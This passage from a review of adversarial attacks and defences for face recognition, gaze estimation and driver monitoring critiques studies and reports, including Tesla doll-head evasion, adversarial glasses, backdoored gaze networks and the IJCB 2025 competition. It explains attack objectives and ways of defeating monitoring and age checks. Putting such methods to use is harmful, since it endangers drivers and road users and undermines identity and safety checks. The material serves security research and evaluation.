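| Eyes only | 95% | 81.7% → 81.7% | 52.2% → 54.5% | 55.7% → 55.1% |
| Eyes only, varied photos | 93% | 87.4% → 85.0% | 51.1% → 51.1% | 69.4% → 50.4% |
| Whole face | 90% | 79.2% → 81.0% | 49.3% → 49.3% | 62.5% → 52.6% |
| Whole face, varied photos | 73% | 84.1% → 82.7% | 50.7% → 50.7% | 60.0% → 49.9% |

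The fast gradient sign method reduced the accuracy of all four networks to about chance. Adversarial training raised accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points and sometimes lowered it, including a 19-point drop for one network against DeepFool.

The results for projected gradient descent look wrong. It takes many small steps and should do at least as well as the single-step method, but it was far weaker, and one network was more accurate under attack (84.1%) than on clean photos (73%). Alparslan and Kim suggest that eye closure is too localised for the attack to alter, but this does not explain why the single-step method, which uses the same gradients, succeeded. Poorly chosen attack settings are a more likely cause, though the paper does not give the perturbation budget needed to check this. Training on images that barely fooled the networks could not have made them much more robust, so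 the experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

The effect of 50% accuracy in a car also depends on which errors the network makes. After training against the fast gradient sign method, three of the four networks had exactly the precision and recall that a network would get by giving every image the same label. If that label was "open", the alarm would never sound, and if it was "closed", the alarm would sound constantly. The paper doesn't report which label it was.

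Alparslan and Kim also treat bad light, blur and poor camera angles as attacks, and hope that a network that resists calculated noise will resist these too. It may not, because calculated noise is designed to exploit the network's weaknesses, unlike a shadow, and a network can resist one kind of disturbance but not the other. Their photos were separate stills rather than frames from a video of a driver, so they can't be used to measure how many warnings an attack would suppress.

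### Drowsiness from the heartbeat

*Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Vitorino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023), a later study of drowsiness attacks, used heart-rate variability (the changes in the time between heartbeats) instead of faces. The data came from electrocardiograms of 14 people, recorded when they were fully awake, moderately tired and sleep-deprived. The researchers labelled a session "drowsy" if most of the person's reaction times were far slower than in the first session.

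The recordings were divided into windows of 60 to 210 seconds, and each window was reduced to 18 numbers, such as the average heart rate. The attack altered these numbers for up to 30 rounds, stopping when the model changed its answer from "drowsy" to "awake". It used only the model's answers and kept the numbers within plausible ranges and combinations.

Before the attack, the best model had an F1 score of 81.6%. This score combines the share of drowsy windows the model found with the share of its "drowsy" predictions that were correct. Under attack, only one of six models stayed above 60%. Adversarial training helped far more than in *Robust SleepNets*. With it, one model kept a score of 79.2% throughout the attack and caught every altered example.

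These scores probably overstate how well the models perform. Neighbouring windows shared half their data, and the researchers assigned windows to training and testing at random, so the training data often included half of a test window. Training and attack also used the same method of altering the numbers, so the results don't show how the models would perform against a different one. Because the attack changed numbers calculated from a heart signal, the experiment provides no evidence about attacks on camera images. A real attacker would have to interfere with the heart sensor or its software.

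### Steering the gaze estimate

A distracted driver who wants to avoid warnings needs the software to report a particular direction, the road ahead. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested attacks of this kind on four networks that estimate gaze from ordinary pictures of the face or eyes. The attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

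angle( G(x′), t ), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

where G(x′) is the estimated gaze direction and t is the direction the attacker wants. The researchers chose four targets, each 45 degrees up or down and 45 degrees to one side, and took many small steps as in projected gradient descent.

The networks differed widely in their vulnerability to the attack. With a budget of 4 levels out of 255, the attack brought the estimate from Full-Face, which analyses the whole face, to within an average of 1.3 degrees of the target. At the same budget, the estimate from Gaze-Net, which uses one grey image of an eye, was still 49 degrees away, and the attack needed 64 levels to bring it within 1.6 degrees. The estimate from a fourth network, CA-Net, which combines the face with both eyes, remained about 37 degrees from the target even at 64 levels.

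Xu and colleagues conclude that CA-Net is robust, which would be remarkable against such strong noise. But the attack altered the face and eye images independently, and one designed for CA-Net's combined inputs might do better. Even when the attack missed its target, CA-Net's estimate could still have been wrong.

The researchers also limited the noise to parts of the face. On Full-Face, altering only the eyes brought the average error relative to the target gaze to 0.3 degrees, while altering only the nose left it at 30 degrees. Changing everything except the eyes, nose and mouth brought the estimate within about 1 degree of the target. A network that receives the whole face can therefore misjudge the gaze even when the eyes are unaltered. Cropping the input to the eyes would prevent attacks that alter only the rest of the face.

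For a physical attack, the researchers designed a round patch to cover part of the face in every picture of one person. The patch moved Full-Face's output to within 10 degrees of the target on average. When they smoothed the pattern, as printing would require, the error grew to 18 and then 38 degrees. They added the patch to image files but did not print it, so its effect in front of a camera is unknown.

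Adversarial training reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. At a budget of 16 levels, it cut Gaze-Net's average error in gaze direction from 34.5 to 24.8 degrees. An error of 25 degrees could still cause a monitoring system to confuse looking at the road with looking at the dashboard.

An attacker can also tamper with the model before it is installed. In a backdoor attack, they plant examples in the training data so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger. *SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and Liu, 2025) used a white square as the trigger and labelled the training faces that had it as looking straight ahead. Four people then sat at a desktop screen and followed a red square from corner to corner. When they wore a piece of white tape on their face, their estimated gaze averaged 1 to 2 degrees from straight ahead. Without the tape, it averaged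 10 to 19 degrees away, as it should have.

This is the clearest result from a physical attack on gaze estimation, and a driver needs no skill to apply the tape. But the attacker must first get poisoned data or a poisoned model into the carmaker's supply chain. The test had only four participants, and they never looked further away than the corners of a screen. A driver reading a phone in their lap turns their eyes, and often their head, much further.

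### A patch over the camera

Distraction classifiers can also use the driver's whole posture. *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) attacked networks that classify side views of drivers as "safe" or "unsafe". A colour camera above the front passenger seat took the photos, which showed 44 drivers. In the proposed scenario, a driver sticks a printed patch on the camera so that the software reports safe driving.

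The researchers designed the patch without gradients. Their program makes a small random change to it, measures how the model's loss responds, and uses the difference to estimate which way to adjust the pattern. They compared it with an earlier patch that did use the models' internals:

| Network | No patch | Patch designed without gradients | Patch designed with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 97.6% | 51.2% | 65.7% |
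| VGG16 | 98.1% | 75.3% | 60.5% |
| MobileNet | 96.8% | 62.8% | 66.0% |
| Xception | 96.0% | 55.3% | 56.7% |

The table gives the share of photos that each network labelled correctly, which doesn't directly measure the risk to the driver. A patch that made the software call safe drivers unsafe would produce extra warnings, but it would lower accuracy just as much as one that made the software miss unsafe driving. Kumar and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately. They also didn't test a plain patch of the same size, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from covering part of the picture.

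They also added the patches to stored photos. A sticker on a real lens would be far too close to be in focus, so the camera would record a blur instead of the printed pattern. A patch on the driver's clothes or seat would be sharper but smaller in the picture.

Infrared cabin cameras also make attacks with printed patterns harder, because their images lack colour and lose much of the texture these patterns depend on. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (2024) describes an attack that avoids this problem with reflective and insulating tape stuck to clothing. The tape changed how bright the clothes looked under infrared light and hid the wearer from a person detector. The materials are cheap, but the experiment did not include attempts to disguise closed eyes or a phone.

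### Fake faces in the driver's seat

Some cars use face recognition to check who is driving, so they must be able to reject photos and masks. According to Biometric Update's *Swiss team claims to make stripped-down biometric presentation attack detection for cars*, holding up a tablet with the authorised driver's photo is enough to fool some systems that check only once, when the engine starts.

To train a better check for fake faces, Idiap recorded 4,046 ten-second videos of 40 real people and 1,790 of fake faces in the driver's seat. The fakes included matte and glossy prints, pictures on screens, rigid masks and flexible silicone masks. Idiap filmed in sun, under cloud, and in bright and dim indoor light, and sometimes switched off one of the two infrared lamps. In some videos the real people wore hats, clear glasses or sunglasses, so that a detector could not treat every covered face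 as a fake.

Kotwal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who collected the videos, trained a small neural network on them and report an overall accuracy of about 98%. The people in the test videos did not appear in the training videos, which makes the result more credible. But the test set had 1,296 real and 529 fake videos, so the overall accuracy could be high even if the network did worse on the fakes. If accuracy was measured per video and every error was on a fake, the network would have accepted about 7% of the fakes as real.

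The dataset is useful for driver monitoring because a picture of an alert face could in principle satisfy an eye-closure check as well as an identity check. The researchers tested whether software could tell the fakes from real faces, but they didn't test whether the fakes would stop a drowsiness warning, and the listed conditions don't include driving. A newer dataset from Idiap includes vehicle motion and fake faces, but it is for border control and shows people through the car's windows.

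### Vision-language models in the cabin

Carmakers are also trying out vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a cabin picture. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, looked for scenes that such models get wrong. Their program renders a cabin, asks twelve questions about it, such as whether the driver wears a seat belt or holds a phone, and compares the answers with the known scene. It then changes or combines the scenes that caused the most trouble, and repeats. The table shows how often at least one answer was wrong:

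| System | Scenes chosen by the search | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% |

These are ordinary failures, not attacks. Like an attack, the search looks for inputs that cause errors, but it does so by moving luggage, changing the lighting or unfastening the belt, and the correct answers change with the scene. Nobody added noise or tried to deceive the model. The failure rates overstate the danger to drivers, because a single wrong answer, even about a cola can, counts as a failure. The most common mistake for both BMW prototypes was misjudging the direction of a baby seat, and no question covered closed eyes or gaze.

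The researchers recreated 53 of the scenes in a real vehicle, with people, real objects and a doll for the baby. For 89% of the answers, the lighter BMW prototype was either right about both the rendered and the real scene or wrong about both. This supports using rendered scenes to find faults early, although the system was a prototype and judged single pictures.

*Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* (Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on videos of drivers' actions, again without an attack. The best model scored 48.9 out of 100 for its descriptions of detailed actions such as opening a bottle, as judged by GPT-4o. Further training on such descriptions raised this to 79.8. On videos from a different collection, the same training raised the score from 66.1 to 76.3, so part of the gain carried over to unfamiliar recordings. The model received only about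 one frame a second, so a two-second eye closure would appear in about two frames.

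## Reports from systems in use

Most reported attacks on face software outside laboratories are simple presentation attacks or disguises. Some drivers, for example, have fooled the monitoring system in ordinary cars with just a plastic head. The best-known exception, an optimised adversarial pattern that unlocked phones in 2021, was a company's demonstration rather than a crime.

### Model heads in front of a Tesla camera

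WIRED reported in June 2026 that Tesla drivers in China were using small model heads to defeat the cabin camera's attention monitoring. According to Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla*, one Model 3 owner told WIRED that he drove for about 30 minutes with Autopilot on without getting a distraction warning. Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must supervise it. Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) adds that the Model 3 owner was eating sunflower seeds with one hand and filming with the other.

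This is a presentation attack. Nobody is reported to have adjusted the heads' shape or colours to fool Tesla's software, as the makers of an adversarial mask would. Some of the heads look like celebrities, but that makes no difference to a system that tracks head position and eye movement without checking the driver's identity. A model head never closes its eyes, so a drowsiness measure based on eye closure would detect no drowsiness. Software could treat the lack of blinking as suspicious, but Carscoops mentions drivers who used a screen showing a blinking, moving face instead.

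The half-hour drive is limited evidence because nobody describes a similar drive without the head, and because it is unclear what the car was checking. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) recalls over 2 million cars in China* (2026) reports that the standard driving assistance in these cars monitored drivers by sensing force on the steering wheel, and that Tesla used the camera in China only with its newer supervised self-driving features. If the driver was using standard Autopilot, there may have been no camera check to fool. But with both hands busy, he should then have received a warning to hold the wheel, and Electrek reports no alerts. He may have been using the newer features, with the name "Autopilot" applied loosely to them.

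Other evidence that the heads work comes from articles that draw on the same WIRED story, so they are not independent tests. Electrek describes customer reviews from people who wanted to look at their phones, eat or nap while the car drove, and InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* reports that a head effectively disables the warnings. Neither Electrek nor Carscoops quotes a reply from Tesla.

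Drivers were defeating attention monitoring before cars used cameras for it. Earlier devices put weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, and the US road safety regulator ordered the seller of one to stop. ECNS's *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (2026) reports that in February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court warned that some drivers had installed unauthorised devices to get around safety monitoring. According to All About Industries, the case behind the ruling dates from September 2025 and involved a steering-wheel device, so it was not an attack on face software. Devices that fool wheel sensors and devices that fool cameras both work because the car measures a sign of attention, such as force on the wheel or a face pointing forward, which an object can supply when the driver is not paying attention.

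### The recall in China

On 21 August 2026, about two months after the WIRED report, China's market regulator published a recall of 2,740,642 Model 3 and Model Y cars that Tesla had built in China between March 2019 and December 2025. The official notice, 国家市场监督管理总局's *特斯拉（上海）有限公司、特斯拉汽车（北京）有限公司召回部分国产及进口纯电动汽车* (2026), attributes the recall to monitoring that does not adequately alert a driver who looks away from the road while the car is steering itself in an assisted driving mode. This could make a collision more likely if the driver does not intervene in time. The notice does not mention the model heads.

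The regulator objected that standard assisted driving relied only on a steering-wheel check to monitor the driver. The remedy is a free software update that adds monitoring by the cabin camera to that check. Model heads are useful only where the camera is checking the driver, so they exploit a different weakness from the one the regulator identified. Electrek points out that the update extends the kind of monitoring that drivers had just learned to defeat.

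In *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*, Hilotin interprets the recall as an official declaration that an object imitating a watchful driver cannot replace real attention. The reports about model heads could have affected the recall's timing, but the published reason contains no evidence that they did.

The cars may have lacked the check simply because their cabin cameras were off. In 2021, when the Chinese government was scrutinising Tesla's cameras and use of data, the company said it had not turned on the cabin cameras in its Chinese cars. In the United States, a recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023 had already led to stronger checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The Chinese recall adds a similar safeguard, and the reasons for it hold even if no one uses a model head.

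The update should make inattention harder to hide, but how much harder depends on what the driver wants to do. A driver who wants to sleep may now have to defeat both the wheel check and the camera. A fake face might be enough for someone who reads a phone with one hand on the wheel, because that hand already satisfies the wheel check.

### Crashes and missing evidence

There appears to be no public report of a crash in which investigators found that a model head had defeated the driver monitoring. Electrek lists several crashes involving Tesla's driving software, including one in which a car went through a railway gate seconds before a train arrived. These crashes show the danger of poor supervision, but Electrek doesn't link any of them to a fake face.

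In October 2026 the California Highway Patrol released dashcam video of a Tesla hitting one of its cars and injuring two people. The driver claimed to have been asleep with self-driving on (Viviani, 2026, *Tesla driver claims he was asleep on self-driving before hitting CHP cruiser*). If so, the monitoring did not keep the driver awake. But people can fall asleep in a car that nobody has tampered with, so the crash is evidence about defeated monitoring only if investigators find a device used to defeat it or a recording that shows one.

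Police often miss what a driver was doing before a crash, so the lack of confirmed cases is not strong evidence that such crashes don't happen. Leadfoot (2026), in *Study*, describes research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared phone data with police reports for almost 17,000 crashes in four US states. The police reports left out 96% of the active phone use recorded in the phone data.

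As an illustration, suppose police were equally bad at noticing devices that defeat driver monitoring, and that 25 crashes had involved one. If each crash had an independent 4% chance of being recorded correctly, the chance that none of the 25 appeared in the records would be

0.96²⁵ ≈ 36%

The real chance of detection could be higher, since a plastic head in a crashed car is easier to notice than a phone put back in a pocket, or lower if the driver removes the head before the police arrive. Nobody has published a comparison for these devices like the one for phones.

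Reports from drivers can't fill this gap because people who post videos of a successful trick are not a random sample. Those who used it quietly or found that it didn't work may never mention it. Sales figures would show how many heads people bought, but not how many buyers used one on the road.

### Phones, payments and identity checks

The clearest case of an optimised adversarial attack on products in everyday use is a phone demonstration by RealAI, a Chinese company that sells AI security products. In January 2021 the company announced that its researchers had enrolled one person's face on 20 phones, then had someone else try to unlock them while wearing glasses printed with a calculated pattern. That person unlocked all 19 Android phones in about 15 minutes, but could not unlock the iPhone 11.

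The result matters because it was impersonation, which was untested or proved difficult in most physical trials. But the same two people took part in the tests on all 19 phones, so the successes were not independent. If face recognition software happened to rate their faces as similar, this would have helped on every phone. Phones from different makers may also use similar recognition software. A stronger test would include many pairs of people and compare the patterned glasses with plain ones. RealAI also had a commercial interest in showing that phones were insecure.

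The iPhone probably resisted the glasses because Face ID projects infrared dots to measure the shape of a face, and a flat printed pattern does not reproduce another person's nose or cheekbones. Many Android phones at the time used only an ordinary front camera. The demonstration gives little information about phones that measure depth, since one iPhone resisting one pair of glasses does not show that depth sensing stops every attack.

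The British consumer organisation Which? reported in 2023 that a printed photo of the owner had unlocked 19 of the 48 phone models it had tested since October 2022. This presentation attack needs no optimised pattern and exploits a different weakness from RealAI's glasses. The photo shows the right person, so the recogniser's match is correct, but the phone fails to detect that no live person is present. A phone that rejects photos could still unlock for a live attacker wearing adversarial glasses.

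In 2019 the US company Kneron reported presentation attacks on payment and travel systems. It said its staff had fooled Chinese payment systems with a realistic mask of another person, and a self-boarding terminal at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam with a photo on a phone screen. Kneron sells face recognition technology, so it had a commercial interest in showing that competitors' systems fail. A boarding terminal serves a different purpose from passport control, so fooling one is little evidence that the other can be fooled.

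In 2021 Shanghai prosecutors described a fraud in which two people turned photos of strangers into moving faces, used them to pass a tax system's identity check, and then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan (roughly $76 million). The moving faces imitated real people and, as far as the public accounts show, were not adversarial examples. The case came to light through a criminal investigation, one of the few ways a successful attack on a face check becomes public.

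### Age checks

Children have passed age checks by using another face or drawing on their own. In July 2025, as new British online safety rules took effect, users of the chat service Discord showed that its face check would accept a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. The game let them change the character's expression, which helped when the check required a movement. This was a presentation attack because users showed the camera an artificial face on a screen. The age estimate itself may have been reasonable, since the character looks like a grown man.

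After the game platform Roblox began requiring age checks for chat in January 2026, WIRED described a video in which a child drew stubble and wrinkles on their face and the system accepted them as an adult. Drawn-on facial hair is a simple disguise on a live face, like the Santa beard in *From Phreaking to Sneaking*.

A video of one child passing does not prove that the drawing worked, because age estimators also accept some children without any disguise, about 12% on average in the 2026 age-verification experiment. At that rate, if 1,000 children each tried once with a drawing that had no effect, about 120 would pass, and a few of their videos could make the trick look reliable. A convincing report would show the system rejecting the child several times without the drawing and then accepting the same child several times with it.

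These cases are better evidence about the whole age check than about the age estimator inside it, because a service may also ask for a turn of the head, compare several frames or allow repeated attempts, and each choice affects how easily someone gets through. If a child can try ten times, a disguise that works 20% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, assuming the attempts are independent. The real figure would be lower if the same face and drawing kept failing for the same reason.

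Services could measure some of this evasion by comparing the results of face checks with reliable evidence of age, such as an identity document. But the children who evade a check are the least likely to supply that evidence. An anonymous survey might reach more of them, though some would falsely claim to have used tricks and others would not admit to anything.

### Police and border cameras

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone evading a police or border camera with an optimised adversarial pattern. The projected patterns, patches and face paint described earlier come from experiments. The documented problem at borders is morphed passport photos, which criminals have used in real documents.

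The lack of reports may be because adversarial attacks are rare, or because successful ones raise no alert and leave no trace. Even when an attack fails, the officer who stops the wearer may mistake the adversarial pattern for unusual make-up.

People who want to avoid cameras also have simpler options than adversarial examples. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators wore masks and tried to block cameras with umbrellas or dazzle them with lasers, and the government banned face coverings that October. These tactics are good evidence that people wanted to avoid identification, but they do not show how many succeeded or whether the police were using live face recognition at the time.

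Ordinary masks, which require no calculation to design, can greatly reduce the accuracy of face recognition. In July 2020 NIST tested 89 algorithms on photos with digitally added masks. The best algorithms failed to match about 5% of the masked faces to unmasked photos of the same people, compared with about 0.3% when nobody wore a mask. Many otherwise accurate algorithms missed between 20% and 50%. *Adversarial Camouflage* reports an average error rate of about 20% for its best chevrons in photos of real, painted faces. The tests differ too much to rank the two methods directly, and developers have since improved their software for masked faces.

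In 2019 a man covered his face as he walked past a police face recognition trial in Romford, east London. Officers stopped him and photographed him, then fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after an argument. The covering may have worked against the camera, but it attracted the officers' attention, as a mask is likely to do when few other people are wearing one. Adversarial make-up or an ordinary-looking pair of adversarial glasses may therefore have an advantage over a simple disguise, provided that it works at the distance and angle of a street camera.

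Realistic masks can avoid that suspicion. In 2010 a young man boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Canada in a silicone mask that made him look elderly, and the crew became suspicious only after he took it off during the flight. The mask fooled people at close range, but the public accounts don't describe him passing a face recognition system, which might have given a different result.

To measure how often people evade the cameras, police would have to put volunteers on a test watchlist, send them past a working camera with and without disguises, and count how many times the system fails to recognize them. The result would apply only to those disguises and that camera.

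## Experiments with defences

Researchers have tried to protect face software by retraining the recogniser, by cleaning or screening the images it receives, and by adding checks around it. Most published defences do well against attackers who don't know about them. Fewer tests include attackers who know about the defence, and those tests usually show smaller gains.

### Training on attacked faces

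At each step of adversarial training, the program attacks the network in its current state, then adjusts the network to reduce its errors on the attacked images. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

where δ is the change to the photo x, y is the correct label and J is the loss. Finding the true maximum for a large network is impractical, so the program approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent.

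Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tried this on a closed-set network that recognises ten people. They raised the budget in stages during training, then attacked each version with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The table shows how often the network named the right person:

| Largest budget in training | No attack | Attack of 4 levels | Attack of 8 levels | Attack of 16 levels |
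|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 levels | 97.4% | 85.7% | 46.6% | 5.1% |
| 8 levels | 96.2% | 88.9% | 69.4% | 9.6% |
| 16 levels | 90.6% | 83.8% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| 32 levels | 80.9% | 74.0% | 63.8% | 43.6% |

The training works against the kind of noise it uses, but it makes the network worse at recognising unaltered photos. Training with 16 levels raised the error rate on unaltered photos from about 1% to 9%.

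Kilany and Mahfouz attribute this loss of accuracy in face recognisers to distortion of the embedding space. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) measured it on FaceNet. Training on single-step attacks lowered accuracy on LFW from 99.13% to 98.27%, almost doubling the errors. They also trained ArcFace with four methods from object recognition, which made it worse both on ordinary images and under attack. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, the retrained versions matched 88% to 97% of ordinary same-person pairs, compared with 99.8% before. Under attack they matched only 11% to 18%, compared with 34% for ArcFace with no defence.

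### Triplets instead of labels

An open-set recogniser has no label y for the training to protect. StyleAT, the defence that Shapira and colleagues published in September 2026, uses triplets of photos instead. Each triplet has an anchor a, another photo p of the same person, and a photo n of somebody else. The loss is

L = max( 0, S(n, a) − S(p, a) + μ )

where S is the similarity of two photos' embeddings and μ is a small margin. The loss is zero only if the anchor is closer to its own person than to the stranger by at least μ. As an illustration, suppose μ is 0.2 and the anchor scores 0.5 against p and 0.1 against n. The loss is then zero. If an attack on the anchor lowers the first score to 0.15, the loss rises to 0.15 and training pulls the two photos of the same person back together.

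The program first attacks the anchor. It then chooses as n the other person in the current batch of photos who is most similar to the altered anchor, so the network always trains on the person who is hardest to tell apart from it.

StyleAT adds up three such losses:

L = λ₁ · L_clean + λ₂ · L_semantic + λ₃ · L_pixel

The weights λ sum to 1. The clean term uses unaltered photos to preserve ordinary accuracy. For the semantic term, BoundStyle changes visible features of the anchor, such as age or pose, in three steps instead of the full attack's 30. The pixel term adds noise of up to 24 levels on top of those edits, because DiffPrivate appears to combine semantic edits with pixel noise. Shapira and colleagues trained two recognisers this way, ResNet and RepVGG, each of which took about four days on eight graphics processors.

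### How much StyleAT helps

The largest gains from StyleAT depend heavily on what the attacker knows. If the attacker builds the images against the original recogniser, StyleAT raises the share of faces still matched by up to 33.3 percentage points for BoundStyle and 50.9 for DiffPrivate, which was not part of the training. If the attacker has full access to the retrained recogniser, the largest gains are 15.3 and 20.9 points. The paper's introduction gives different maximums of 28.6 points for BoundStyle and 46.3 for DiffPrivate.

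Under DiffPrivate's strongest attack, the original RepVGG matched 38.0% of LFW pairs. The version trained with StyleAT matched 88.9% when the attacker didn't know about that training, but 50.0% when the attacker could use the new version's gradients.

The gains were also smaller for slight edits, which are the fairest test because people can usually still recognise the face. At BoundStyle's smallest setting, StyleAT helped by 4 to 8 points against an attacker with full access, but the margins of error overlapped. On the VGG-Face photos, the margins overlapped at every setting. The evidence for an improvement is much stronger for moderate and large edits on LFW.

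With the defences, accuracy on unaltered pairs rose on LFW and stayed level or fell on VGG-Face, but each change amounts to a single pair of photos. The threshold allowed a false-accept rate of 1%, which is far too lenient for a watchlist, and a larger drop in accuracy could appear at a stricter threshold.

Shapira and colleagues tested StyleAT only on edited image files, and only against dodging, not impersonation.

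### Training with patches

Ordinary adversarial training assumes that an attack changes every pixel a little, but glasses and stickers change a small area as much as the attacker likes. Wu and colleagues simulated printed eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the image. Their best adversarially trained network identified fewer than 40% of the faces correctly under a strong attack, and fewer than 70% without one. The accuracy of randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a photo and takes a majority vote, stayed below 20% and often fell nearly to zero.

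They therefore trained the network instead on photos partly covered by a rectangle of noise. The program slides a grey rectangle over each photo to find the position that raises the loss most, then fills it with calculated noise of almost any strength. The rectangle covers about 10% of the photo and looks nothing like a pair of glasses, but it also hides one area behind an adversarial pattern. Networks trained this way resisted the glasses far better and also withstood patches twice as large as the training rectangles.

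Two of the same researchers later found limits to the method. In *FACESEC*, Tong and colleagues retrained five closed-set recognisers with rectangles and attacked them with simulated stickers, glasses and face masks. Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five. On FaceNet, their success rate fell from 100% to 24%, but the training helped much less against glasses and stickers. For VGGFace, the training helped more against glasses and stickers than against masks. Testing only one worn object could easily mislead a developer about the others.

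Patch training also gave little protection against semantic edits. In the StyleAT experiments, it raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 16.7 points, presumably because it teaches the network to resist pixel noise, but lowered accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 6 points. A newer defence, *RADAP* (2023), is designed to handle patches of unfamiliar shape. On closed-set systems, it performed consistently well against such patches, including those with randomly generated shapes.

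### Cleaning the image

A filter in front of the recogniser can remove an attack without retraining. Simple filters such as JPEG compression and blur work best on fine noise, so they helped against DiffPrivate but hardly helped against BoundStyle, whose edits are smooth.

DiffPure is a stronger cleaner that uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. It adds random noise to the photo to drown out the attacker's pattern, then has the model reconstruct the picture. DiffPure raised the share of faces matched by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate, more than any simple filter did, but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle.

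Shapira and colleagues suggest that DiffPure works when the attack's structure resembles what a diffusion model handles, as DiffPrivate's does. A simpler explanation for the backfire may be that BoundStyle's output is already a realistic face, so the model has nothing to correct, while the added noise destroys some of the detail that still identified the person. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. In both cases the attacker built the images without knowing about DiffPure.

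FaceGuard uses a detector to score each photo for signs of attack and sends only those with high scores to a purifier, a network that estimates the attacker's noise and subtracts it. Deb and colleagues tested it against six types of attack aimed at ArcFace. The share of attacked pairs that ArcFace matched rose from 34.3% to 77.5%, compared with 61.4% for the best earlier purifier. The share for ordinary pairs barely changed, from 99.82% to 99.81%. More than a fifth of the attacked pairs still failed to match, even though none of the attackers had taken FaceGuard into account.

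### Detecting an altered face

A detector classifies an image as clean or attacked. Its main weakness is that it learns the particular attacks in its training data. Deb and colleagues trained one on images from a finished attack generator and tested it on AdvFaces, where it was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

FaceGuard instead trains the detector and the generator together. The generator receives random numbers along with each photo, and training rewards it for turning different numbers into different noise. As the generator improves, it keeps producing new patterns for the detector to train on. This raised accuracy on AdvFaces to 99.84%, and the average over all six attacks was 99.81%. The detector missed 46 of 54,984 attacked images, and 44 of those came from an attack that warps the shape of the face instead of adding noise.

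It also flagged 28 of 9,164 genuine photos, or 0.3%. That is harmless if the system merely cleans a flagged photo, but a police force that scanned three million faces would get about 9,000 false flags. Shapira and colleagues also object that people use beauty filters for innocent reasons, so a system that rejected every edited face would turn away many legitimate users. Even a perfect detector would not show who the person is. A door can stay locked without that information, but an automatic watchlist camera still has to identify the person.

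### The 2025 competition

The best comparison of detectors and hardened recognisers comes from a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, gave entrants photos from CelebA and LFW, with examples of ten attack methods. Entrants had to separate attacked photos from clean ones in the detection track and recognise people despite the attacks in the resilience track.

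The organisers then used a private set of photos and four methods, three of which were new to the entrants. Two add calculated noise. The other two corrupt the picture without optimisation, by overlaying a grid of black lines or by changing the most significant bits of the pixel values.

For detection, the organisers ranked each entry on four measures and added up the ranks, so a low total was best:

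| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean photos flagged | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 16 |

The winning network, from the University of Bologna, was trained to identify each of the ten training attacks, and it added up its scores for them to decide whether a photo was clean. It missed very few attacks, but if one photo in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 35 false alarms for each attack it caught. Team-Roma flagged far fewer clean photos but missed more attacks, mainly because it often failed to detect the grid.

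In the resilience track, the score was (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate). EER, the equal error rate, is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, and guessing would give 50%. Team-Roma won with 0.512, using FaceNet with a blur filter in front. Gradient Ascent, which cleaned photos with an image-restoration network, scored 0.424, and SaeidUCC, which used adversarial training, scored 0.239. These are the error rates without an attack and the success rates of each attack:

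| Test | Blur | Restoration | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, no attack | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Dodging: black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging: changed bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Dodging: noise in patches | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging: noise calculated at several scales | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation: noise in patches | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
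| Impersonation: noise calculated at several scales | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |

Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur with much of the winner's success. But the winner's recogniser was also far more accurate to begin with, and the competition did not test it without the blur. Restoration stopped more of the patch noise despite starting from lower accuracy. The adversarially trained entry did so poorly on clean photos that its score is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

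No entry performed well against the grid or the changed bits. Blur cannot restore features that the grid has covered. Both distortions visibly damage the picture, so a guard or a simple quality check might reject it, but that may not deter someone trying to evade recognition at an unattended camera.

### Attackers who know the defence

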